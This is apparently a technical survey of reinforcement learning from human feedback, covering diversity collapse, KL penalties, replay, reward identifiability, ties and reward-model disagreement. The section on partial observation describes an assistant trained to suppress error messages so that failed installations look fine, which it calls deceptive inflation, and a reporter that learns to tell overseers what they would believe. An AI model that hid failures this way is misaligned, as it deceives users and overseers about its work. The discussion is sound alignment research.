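In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prepared a language model that already had all the candidate behaviours, which were five different styles of writing database queries to answer questions. They trained it with reinforcement learning and sampled 32 answers to each question. Each style had its own opening words, so the researchers could count the styles.

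Before reinforcement learning, the model used all five styles. After GRPO with the usual KL penalty, most of its answers were in a single style. A failure to try the other styles can't explain this, since the model had used them all at the start. But the styles may not have been exactly tied, because the reward would have favoured any style that was slightly more accurate.

A penalty called forward KL preserved more of the styles than the usual one, reverse KL. Reverse KL, written KL(policy‖reference), stays finite even for a cup robot that always goes left. Forward KL swaps the two distributions to give KL(reference‖policy), which is infinite for the same robot because the reference policy sometimes goes right.

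A drawback of forward KL is that it also penalises the learner for abandoning behaviours that fail. Li, Zhou and colleagues therefore apply it only to questions that the starting model already answers correctly almost every time, and train the model to keep giving its earlier correct answers.

The same paper measures the loss of variety on ordinary database questions in an eight-billion-parameter model. GRPO raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 42.4% to 58.5%, but the share of questions it solved within 16 attempts fell from 75.0% to 67.7%. With a reverse KL penalty, that share fell to 71.8% instead. On a second set of questions, about databases from other domains, the share fell from 93.2% to 80.6% with or without the penalty.

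When the researchers applied a symmetric divergence related to forward KL to all the training questions, the model solved 76.6% of the first set within 16 attempts, slightly more than before training. But its most likely answer was right 57.4% of the time, slightly less often than with plain GRPO.

### Replay against KL penalties

If rare solutions disappear because the learner stops producing them, one remedy is to store them. D'Aliberti and colleagues built a set of puzzles called ModeBench, in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is. The tasks include colouring a graph, reaching a number by arithmetic and choosing ingredients for a snack.

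Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced variety in most cases. For a model with three billion parameters, the diversity score fell in 14 of 15 combinations of task and algorithm. On one programming task, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with a variant of GRPO that number fell to as few as 22.

The replay method keeps the first example of each correct solution and regularly trains the model to produce all the stored solutions for a puzzle, with equal weight. With k stored solutions, the push on each is proportional to 1/k − p, where p is the model's probability of producing that solution. The push is strongest when p is close to zero, where ordinary training has almost no effect. In the comparison with longer training and larger groups, replay reached a diversity score of 0.376 without extra attempts. It also raised the share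 of puzzles solved within eight attempts from 44% to 75%.

Storing only the first solution to each puzzle produced 58% of the gain in variety, even though one might expect a single stored solution to crowd out the others. A likely reason is that the model kept succeeding on more puzzles, which gave it more chances to find other solutions.

The researchers also compared replay with a reverse KL penalty. At the strongest setting they tried (β = 0.3), the results on two of the tasks were very different:

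| Task | Method | Diversity score | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| Choosing ingredients | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| Steps for solving equations | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Steps for solving equations | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The penalty worked best on the ingredients task, where the starting model already had a diversity score of 0.91 and was worth staying close to. On equations, it preserved a little more variety than replay, but the model solved only a quarter as many problems.

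Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a similar trade-off in a much simpler setting. They trained a one-layer network to find paths between points in a graph and counted the different correct paths it gave in 100 attempts. Without a penalty, the network reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs but ended up giving only one path per pair. A KL penalty preserved many paths but limited accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. Their explanation is that the penalty limits the probability of any correct step that was unlikely under the starting model.

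A KL penalty also does little to preserve both solutions when they are only nearly tied. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that the optimum under a fixed penalty concentrates on one strategy if its reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β, so even a small absolute advantage can matter. If one method solves a problem 80% of the time and another 75%, then at β = 0.01 the optimum multiplies the initial ratio of the first method's probability to the second's by e^5, or about 148.

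### New solutions or sharper old ones?

How much the starting model determines the outcome depends on whether reinforcement learning can find solutions that the model did not effectively have before. In 2025, Yue and colleagues challenged the idea that it can. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that reinforcement learning often improved the first attempt but did not extend the range of problems that a model could solve in many attempts, and sometimes narrowed it. On this view, training only makes solutions the model already had more likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open.

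Several later results support the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems for which a small model's most likely answer was wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts. The trained model solved 19, and none of the ten that the starting model had failed to solve. The developers therefore cancelled a longer training run, although they acknowledge that they did not test recipes designed for long runs.

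Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can lead to new solutions. *KARL* (2026) reports on an agent trained for knowledge tasks over several rounds of reinforcement learning. Its best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in 16, and it solved some previously unsolved tasks. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over 2,000 further steps after progress seemed to have stopped. This is weaker evidence for new solutions, because accuracy also rises with sharpening, where the model becomes more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

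Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts allowed. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 10% per attempt. In 64 attempts, the starting model has a 6% chance of success and the trained model 99.9%, so the solution looks new. In 5,000 attempts, the starting model has a 99% chance, so the same change looks like sharpening. KARL's comparison stops at 16 attempts, so the starting model might well have found the same solutions with more attempts.

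*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes a strict definition, under which training expands a model's capability only if the model solves a problem that the starting model could not solve in any number of attempts. Hardly any written answer could meet this standard, because a softmax gives every possible output some probability. It is more useful to ask how unlikely a solution can be before training fails to pick it up. That limit is the sampling threshold discussed earlier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning provide no reward to learn from, and proposes a graded sequence of problems to get around this.

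The survey suggests that conflicting findings often reflect how well the starting model suits the task. Results from Li, Zhou and colleagues fit this suggestion. They used GRPO to train two models on mathematics and measured the share of problems each solved within a set number of attempts, which ranged from 8 to 64 depending on the test. The average across tests fell from 55.1% to 51.8% for a general-purpose model, but rose from 65.4% to 67.7% for one specialised in mathematics. Even the specialised model scored lower on the hardest tests after training.

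When an overseer rates several behaviours as equally good, the evidence suggests that the learner usually ends up with one that the starting model produces reasonably often. Long or carefully staged training may add other candidates.

### Would more exploration remove the arbitrary choice?

More exploration would give more behaviours a chance to earn a reward, but there is a good argument that this only delays collapse, because the learner still samples from its own changing policy. Even a robot that never fails can lose variety through chance alone. Suppose it goes left half the time and right the other half, and a basic algorithm that does not subtract the average reward reinforces whichever route it has just taken. If one update moves the probability of going left to either 60% or 40%, the average is still 50%, but the chance that two trips take different routes falls from 50% to 48% either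 way.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, falls on average even if every reply earns the same reward. This also holds when every reply earns −1, although common replies are then punished most often.

The proof requires entropy to be concave along each possible update, meaning that its graph curves downwards. For a robot with two routes and freely adjustable scores, this holds only until the robot chooses one route about 82% of the time, so the theorem explains only how collapse begins. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result without this condition, using the distance from an even split instead of entropy. GRPO avoids this particular effect when all the replies in a group are correct. Larger groups also reduce the noise, but they don't stop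 the drift that follows from an uneven start.

Huang, Xu and Li had a second language model suggest four different methods for each training problem, so the learner did not have to discover them. A four-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO scored 43.3% on a 2026 mathematics competition with or without the suggestions. When the researchers added a penalty that kept any of the four methods from growing faster than the others, the score rose to 56.7%. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model solved about four more, and accuracy is an indirect measure of how many methods it kept using. Still, the comparison suggests that finding alternatives helps little unless training also preserves them.

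Bonuses for random behaviour have had mixed results. One failed to prevent collapse in Sinha and colleagues' grid world. But when d'Aliberti and colleagues tuned the settings of ordinary training for correctness, a small entropy bonus worked best on two of the five tasks. On the arithmetic puzzles, it raised the share solved within eight attempts from 49% to 64%.

With a different learning rule, exploration can be enough to preserve variety. Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible step instead of making a step more likely whenever it leads to success. If the learner keeps trying every step, its estimates for all the valid steps approach the same value, however often it has taken each one. In their experiments, Q-learning preserved a variety of correct paths, but only with rewards for individual steps. When the reward depended on the whole path,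 accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Replay works with ordinary policy gradient and means the learner doesn't have to rediscover a solution, but it can keep only solutions the learner has already found. With d'Aliberti and colleagues' smallest model, the store for each puzzle had room for 16 solutions but held an average of 1.2 to 6.9, depending on the task. The programming problems had an average of 229 valid solutions each, so the starting model and chance in early sampling still determined which few the learner practised.

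## How much of what the overseer wants can comparisons reveal?

An automatic checker gives the cup robot its reward directly, but an overseer who compares two trips only chooses between them, so engineers have to infer the rewards from many such choices. Several reward functions can fit even an unlimited number of honest comparisons, and the robot may behave differently under each of them.

### From choices back to rewards

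The Bradley–Terry formula can also include a factor β for how decisive the overseer is. With total rewards G₁ and G₂, the chance that the overseer prefers the first behaviour is then

σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

An overseer with a large β almost always picks the better behaviour, and one with β = 0 guesses. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.)

If β = 1 and three trips are worth 3, 2 and 0 points, the overseer prefers the first trip to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 88%, and the first to the third 95%. If the trips were worth 103, 102 and 100 points, these percentages would not change, because the formula depends only on the differences in points.

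The calculation also works in reverse, since a 73% preference always corresponds to a one-point difference. Engineers who knew every percentage exactly could therefore work out all the totals, apart from a shared constant. Lang and colleagues explain that this constant is harmless because it raises every policy's average reward equally, which leaves the ranking of the policies unchanged.

If β is unknown, comparisons don't determine the scale of the rewards either. An overseer with β = 2 and totals of 1.5, 1 and 0 would make the same choices. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best unless training includes a KL penalty, in which case doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty.

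### Ambiguity and tolerance

A reward function is identifiable from a kind of feedback if unlimited feedback of that kind would single it out. Full identifiability is often unnecessary. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a data source's ambiguity from the ambiguity an application can tolerate. A data source is ambiguous if several reward functions would produce the same data. An application can tolerate that ambiguity if all of those reward functions lead to the same result.

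Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let g(R) be the result of using R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if f(R′) = f(R) always implies g(R′) = g(R).

Suppose the overseer compares only complete trips. One reward function gives the robot a point when it reaches the table. Another gives half a point at the halfway mark and half on arrival, but subtracts the first half point if the robot then fails to reach the table. Without discounting, every trip has the same total under both functions, so comparisons of complete trips cannot distinguish them. This change, called potential shaping, affects when the robot receives its points but not which policy is best.

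Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trips determine the reward function except for potential shaping and the rewards of events that can never occur in the environment. Neither affects the best policy while the environment stays the same. In a new environment, however, those events may become possible, and their rewards could then affect which policy is best.

### A second kitchen

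Suppose that in the training kitchen, the left route always takes 10 steps and the right one 14. The overseer cares about speed, so a delivery is worth 5 points minus 0.25 per step, and a failure is worth 0. A second reward function ignores the number of steps and gives 2.5 points for a delivery by the left route and 1.5 for one by the right. The robot later moves to a mirror image of this kitchen.

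| Kitchen | Behaviour | Reward for speed | Reward for side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Left, 10 steps | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Training | Right, 14 steps | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training | Failure | 0 | 0 |
| Mirrored | Left, 14 steps | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mirrored | Right, 10 steps | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The two functions predict the same percentage for every comparison in the training kitchen, so more comparisons there would not distinguish them. In the mirrored kitchen, a robot that learned the first function would go right, while one that learned the second would go left and lose a point on every trip.

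Comparing two 10-step trips, one on each side, would help distinguish the reward for speed from the reward for side. The overseer would choose each trip equally often under the reward for speed, but would choose the left one 73% of the time under the reward for side. An even split would therefore be strong evidence that the overseer wants speed.

Skalse and colleagues note that if the new environment contains very different situations, the learned reward there will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm. (What trained reward models do in such situations is a matter for experiments.) They also prove that a much smaller change in the environment can have this effect if the data are demonstrations. Suppose that carrying the cup fast leads to a dry delivery or a spill with equal probability, and that these are worth +1 and −1. The average is 0, as it would be if they were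 worth −3 and +3, so a demonstrator who acts on averages would behave identically in both cases. If a fuller cup then raises the chance of a spill to 90%, the average is −0.8 under the true values and +2.4 under the others. Comparisons are more informative here, because an overseer who compares a dry delivery with a spill reveals which is worth more.

### Gambles, short clips and patience

Engineers often ask people to compare short clips instead of complete episodes. The usual model assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that if people do judge clips this way, even unlimited comparisons can fail to determine the best policy in three situations.

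Suppose an overseer never makes mistakes when comparing outcomes. A robot can choose a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a 10-point loss. If a win is worth 11 points, the gamble is worth 0.5 points on average and the robot should take it. If a win is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the robot should not. In both cases, the overseer ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, so the comparisons don't show whether to gamble.

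Mistakes can help reveal how much more the overseer values one outcome than another, because their frequency depends on the size of the difference. But with β = 1, the overseer would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. No realistic dataset would be large enough to measure such rare mistakes accurately, and people's mistakes may not follow the formula anyway.

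Another failure occurs when episodes vary in length but all the clips are equally long. Suppose engineers add 0.5 points to the cup robot's reward for every step, so that it gains 0.25 per step instead of losing 0.25. Every three-step clip is now worth 1.5 points more, so no comparison between them changes. But a 10-step delivery is now worth 7.5 points and a 14-step delivery 8.5, so the robot earns more by taking longer, and most by never arriving. Adding a constant once to each delivery's total, rather than to every step, would not cause this problem. Knox and colleagues report that the usual model performed catastrophically in small grid worlds unless they added a fix for this problem. Skalse and colleagues reach a more favourable result for clips, but they assume that the overseer also compares clips of different lengths.

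Finally, comparisons of single-step clips can't reveal how much the overseer discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot can take 1 point now or wait one step for 2 points. If rewards lose 10% of their value per step, waiting is worth 1.8 points, but if they lose 60%, it is worth only 0.8. Single-step comparisons show only that 2 points are better than 1, which is true at both discount rates. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known applications to language models use single-step clips, with the whole reply as one step. The missing information probably matters little if the conversation ends after that reply, but it could matter for a model that has to plan over many turns.

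Knox and colleagues propose modelling people as comparing clips by regret, which is how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available ones. In one of their examples, the agent loses a point for every step until it reaches a goal. One two-step clip shows it approaching the goal and another shows it moving away. Both total −2, so the usual model, which compares total reward, predicts a tie, although most people would probably prefer the first. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret always determine the best policies, and they found that regret predicted people's choices better in a simple delivery game. But their model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less plausible for tasks they don't understand well.

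### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the overseer has seen everything relevant. In an unseen tie, the overseer relies on beliefs about what happened. Lang and colleagues model this by putting the expected values under those beliefs into the Bradley–Terry formula.

In their example of the hidden error message, an assistant installs graphics drivers on a user's computer. It can then stop, try to install CUDA (a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards) with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user can't tell whether the assistant stopped or failed silently.

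In one version, a success is worth 11 points, stopping 1, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5. Half of all attempts succeed, and a user who sees a silent log considers stopping and a hidden failure equally likely. The user therefore values a silent log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, whichever happened.

| Plan | True average | Average as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
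| Try, with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this user's comparisons favours suppressing errors. The user rates a hidden failure the same as stopping, so it looks better than a visible failure. This changes only if the user is at least five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

A suspicious user causes a different problem. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. Stopping is the best plan, worth 1 point, but the user values it at −4.4. An attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5, and the user values it correctly. Training therefore favours attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the log proves that the assistant is not hiding anything.

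Lang and colleagues prove that something like this must happen whenever such training goes wrong. They assume that each course of events produces one definite observation, and that training finds a policy that looks best to the overseer but isn't. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best, the trained one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means that the policy looks better and the overseer overestimates it more, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. Overjustification means that the policy sacrifices real value so that the overseer underestimates it less.

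The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals the apparent value minus the true value. For the plan that suppresses errors, this difference is 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5. If a policy is worse than the best one but looks at least as good, its difference must be larger, so it must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy.

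An even smaller example shows that the overseer can't always solve the problem by giving different answers. A learner can choose A, B or C. The results of B and C look the same, so any reward learned from the overseer's comparisons must score them equally. C is the best choice, but attempting it sometimes produces A's result instead. If the score for B and C is higher than A's, the learner does best to choose B, which always produces the higher-scoring result. If it is lower, the learner does best to choose A. If the scores are equal, the learner has no reason to prefer any of the three.

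### Can a model of the overseer's beliefs help?

Standard training assumes that the overseer sees everything. One remedy is to model what the overseer believes after each observation. For example, if engineers knew that the overseer considers two explanations equally likely, they could treat the overseer's rating as an average over both.

Lang and colleagues show that two reward functions fit the same comparisons exactly when their averages under the user's beliefs differ by the same constant for every possible observation. Sometimes only the true total rewards meet this condition, because other comparisons determine the rewards that a single observation leaves uncertain.

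In the CUDA example, comparisons don't reveal how much the user values each version of a successful installation. The result looks the same to the user whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and both versions are actually worth 11 points. If the user considers them equally likely, values of 21 with errors suppressed and 1 with normal logging fit the user's comparisons just as well. Under those values, the plan that suppresses errors is worth 8 points on average and the honest attempt is worth −1.5, so a learner with a perfect model of the user could still choose to hide errors.

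In four small simulated tests, standard training failed every time. Training with a correct model of the user's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine which policy was best. These tests used simulated users whose beliefs were known exactly. Real people's beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues prove that a slightly wrong model of the beliefs leads to only slightly wrong rewards, but their proof covers only cases where a correct model would leave no ambiguity.

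The overseer could also ask the system what happened, but training it to answer truthfully raises a similar problem. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

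A truthful reporter would say what the system's internal state implies about the diamond. A human-simulating reporter would say what a person would believe after looking at the camera images. Both give the same answer whenever people judge correctly, so both fit those labels perfectly. They give different answers if a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. If even a few training labels come from people who were fooled, the human-simulating reporter fits the labels better, so training rewards the wrong answer instead of rating the two reporters equally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalties for complexity or slow computation, but found possible counterexamples to each. Lang and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved.

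### What happens to reported ties

Overseers often answer "no preference" when they are allowed to. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots. When two chatbots were almost equally popular, the median share of ties was 21.1%.

Many developers discard ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites the makers of Llama 3, who removed pairs of similar responses from part of their training data. Developers can also make the overseer choose, or count a tie as half a vote for each side, which matches the even split that the Bradley–Terry model predicts for equally good options.

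The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, gives ties a probability of their own. It assumes that people notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α. If d is the reward of A minus the reward of B, then

P(A preferred) = σ(d − α) and P(B preferred) = σ(−d − α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α = log 3, so that equally good options tie half the time:

| Reward difference d | A preferred | Tie | B preferred |
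|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 11% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 2% |

If a preference model includes a probability of ties, training on a reported tie pulls the two rewards together, while a discarded tie has no effect on them. According to *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, plain Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs clearly different rewards, whereas a model with a tie probability keeps the differences near zero.

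Chen and colleagues tested the effect of forced choices on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They added pairs of almost equal quality to the training data and labelled the slightly better reply as the winner. The models translated and summarised less well but stayed closer to the reference policy. A possible theoretical explanation is that the ideal DPO policy, like the optimum under a KL penalty, keeps tied replies in their reference ratio. When they labelled the same pairs as ties and used a preference model that gives ties their own probability, quality no longer fell.

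The benefit is not universal. *RENEW* (2026) compared discarding ties with counting them as half a vote in three simulated puzzle environments, and found small differences that did not consistently favour either method. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a training method estimated how likely each pair was to be a tie. Its average estimate was only slightly higher for pairs that most people called a tie (10.0%) than for pairs on which people agreed unanimously (8.1%).

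An overseer sometimes gives two behaviours the same score but prefers one when comparing them directly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked GPT-5 to score replies from 0 to 100, and many pairs received identical scores. The researchers then asked the model to compare the replies directly in 3,662 tied pairs where one reply was better by their reference standard. It chose one in 97.9% of cases, and 78.5% of its decisions were correct. Tied behaviours may also have different strengths. *EditReward* (2025) gives the example of two edited images, one of which follows the instructions better while the other looks better.

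### Ties as training data

In the two kitchens, a tie between equally long trips on different sides would have ruled out the reward for side. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method called tie training. The method adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, and chooses the winner of each pair by coin toss, so those features don't predict the winner in the added pairs. Adding more of the ordinary comparisons would not help if the irrelevant feature goes along with quality in all of them.

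If a model sees a reward difference of m between two tied responses, its average loss on the pair is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

This loss is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69. The reward for side differs by 1 between equally long trips, which gives a loss of 0.81, so training now favours the reward for speed. A pair to which the model already gives equal rewards has no such effect. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore select the ties for which the current model's rewards differ most.

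They tested this on a language model with one billion parameters that recommended hotels. Irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated with quality in training, and the test reversed this correlation. The model chose the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in a reply, and the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The researchers built both tasks, so they knew which features were irrelevant. With natural data, someone has to judge whether two responses are equally good.

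In a discussion of the post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (2026), proponents of tie training accept that it can't go beyond what a careful judge can assess. In the CUDA example, a user who sees two silent logs would report a tie between an assistant that stopped and one that hid a failure, so tie training on that pair would teach the model to ignore the difference.

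## How does a reward model score differences it was never taught?

An overseer can rate two trips as equally good, but a reward model has to give each trip a numerical score. It computes that score from many features, and a delivery on the left differs from a delivery on the right in several of them. The two scores will hardly ever be exactly equal, though the gap is usually small.

Reward-model training does little to remove small gaps between the scores of behaviours that the overseer rates as equally good. Even if engineers add pairs that the overseer called tied, a gap of m points raises the average loss on those pairs by only about m²/8. For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 0.001 on top of a minimum loss of 0.69. Policy training can then turn the same gap into a strong preference for the higher-scoring behaviour.

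### How a tenth of a point decides

Suppose the reward model scores a delivery by the right-hand route at 1.1 and one by the left-hand route at 1.0, and the reference policy goes right on a third of its successful trips. The optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the reference odds of right against left by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in scores. At β = 0.05, the gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises them from 1 to 2 to 3.7 to 1, or 79% of successful trips.

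| Penalty strength β | Factor for right's odds | Right's share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.99% |

At β = 0.5, the robot goes left more often than right, even though the reward model gives right a higher score. Without the penalty, the best policy would never go left.

A gap this small is very hard to see in the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to an overseer who picks the right-hand trip 52.5% of the time. Even with 1,600 comparisons, that rate is only two standard errors from 50%.

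Sometimes the gap is arbitrary. A reward model trained with a different random seed, or built on a different pretrained model, could just as easily have given going right a score of 0.9, and at β = 0.05 the robot would then go right on only 6% of its successful trips. In other cases the raters slightly favour one side, and every reward model trained on their judgments tends to score that side higher.

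### Same test score, different favourites

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the arbitrary gaps, used T5, a family of language models that is now old and small. The researchers pretrained five copies that differed only in their random seed, which fixed the starting weights and the sample of text. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, with different seeds. They did this at three model sizes and for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, assisting users in dialogue, and keeping summaries faithful to their source.

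The 25 reward models for each task and size performed almost equally well on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. The largest ones identified the better Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. But when models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new replies, any two chose different ones more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for dialogue. Random picks would differ 94% of the time, so the models still had a lot in common. Each model also scored its own picks higher than the other models did, and this gap did not close in larger models.

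Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse. The researchers sampled summaries from the policy during training and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell further under a weak KL penalty and was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds. One would expect this if a policy moves towards replies that its own reward model happens to overrate, since the other models may not share the error.

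The greater effect of pretraining seeds suggests that much of how a reward model extrapolates is set before it sees any human judgments. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When asked to score one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

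Christian and colleagues then tested ten leading reward models on 54 prompts. On the 27 that asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the other 27, which asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized. The researchers found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. Such questions have no correct answer, and ordinary preference data probably contain little information about them, so the pretrained model strongly influences the scores.

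*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measured how much scores varied across ten scoring heads on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each head is a separate final layer that produces its own score. For the same good reply, the median variance across heads was above 3, or a standard deviation of nearly two points. The difference between the scores of a good and a bad reply also varied across heads, so the heads did not differ only by a constant, which would have been harmless.

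The paper describes these heads as ten independently trained reward models, but they share one network, which the researchers froze before training the heads together for half a pass through the data. Some of the disagreement may be left over from the heads' random starting weights. The experiment also can't measure the effect of differences in pretraining, which mattered most in the T5 study.

### What an ensemble can average away

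Averaging the scores of several reward models should shrink the gaps if they are arbitrary, but not if all the models share them. Suppose five independent models each have a gap between left and right, typically about 0.1, whose direction varies from model to model. The average gap is then typically 0.1/√5 ≈ 0.045, and at β = 0.05 it changes the robot's odds by a factor of 2.4 instead of 7.4.

Results from Eisenstein and colleagues are consistent with this. They drew several Reddit summaries from the starting policy, kept the one with the highest score, and measured how often it beat an ordinary summary from the same policy. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time when scored by a single reward model of the largest size, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models with different second-stage seeds, and 90% with an ensemble with different pretraining seeds. A still larger reward model decided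 which summary won, but it was trained on the same comparisons and may have made some of the same errors. Evaluation with a separately trained language model also favoured the ensembles, but it revealed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the replies worse.

Errors that the reward models shared survived the averaging. In dialogue, about half of the policy's answers contained lists after training, both with the ensemble as the reward and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons contained lists, and lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the raters showed no obvious liking for them. Neither a random seed nor a simple habit of the raters explains well why several reward models extrapolated in the same direction. The models might share an inductive bias, or lists may have accompanied something else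 that the raters liked.

Optimising against an ensemble of reward models doubled the length of Reddit summaries, although raters had preferred only slightly longer ones. When the researchers rewarded faithfulness to the source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members can disagree usefully about cases close to their training data and still make the same mistake far from it. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that the overseer would agree with them.

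Banerjee and colleagues propose penalising the policy more heavily for moving towards replies on which the heads disagree. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, 80 times with this change and 80 times without it. The share of runs that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%, with no clear difference in average reward. In the algorithm as printed, the penalty strength is 1 in the runs without the change and equals the variance in the runs with it. Since the variances they measured were mostly well above 1, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty overall.

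### Raters who prefer familiar text

A habit of the raters can break ties even if the reward model copies their judgments perfectly. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and predictable, and measures familiarity by how probable a pretrained language model finds the text. The reward then becomes

r = r_true + α log π_ref + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of a reply and α is the strength of the habit. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty gives

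p ∝ π_ref^γ · e^(r_true/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several replies are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref^γ. Without the habit (α = 0), γ is 1 and the replies keep their reference ratio. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which further favours replies that were already more likely under the reference model.

Suppose the cup robot's overseer slightly prefers the more familiar route, with α = 0.05. The left route is twice as likely under the reference policy, so it scores 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035 points higher, which corresponds to a 50.9% chance of being preferred. At β = 0.05, γ is 2, and the ratio of left to right grows from 2:1 to 4:1. The KL penalty would preserve the original ratio if the routes were exactly tied, but here it only limits how much the ratio increases.

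To test for the habit, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that people tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

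Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clearer reply may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect sound judgment. The size of the effect also depends on reply length, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole reply. At β = 0.05, γ would then be about 1.11, a mild sharpening. For one-token answers at the same β, γ would be above 12.

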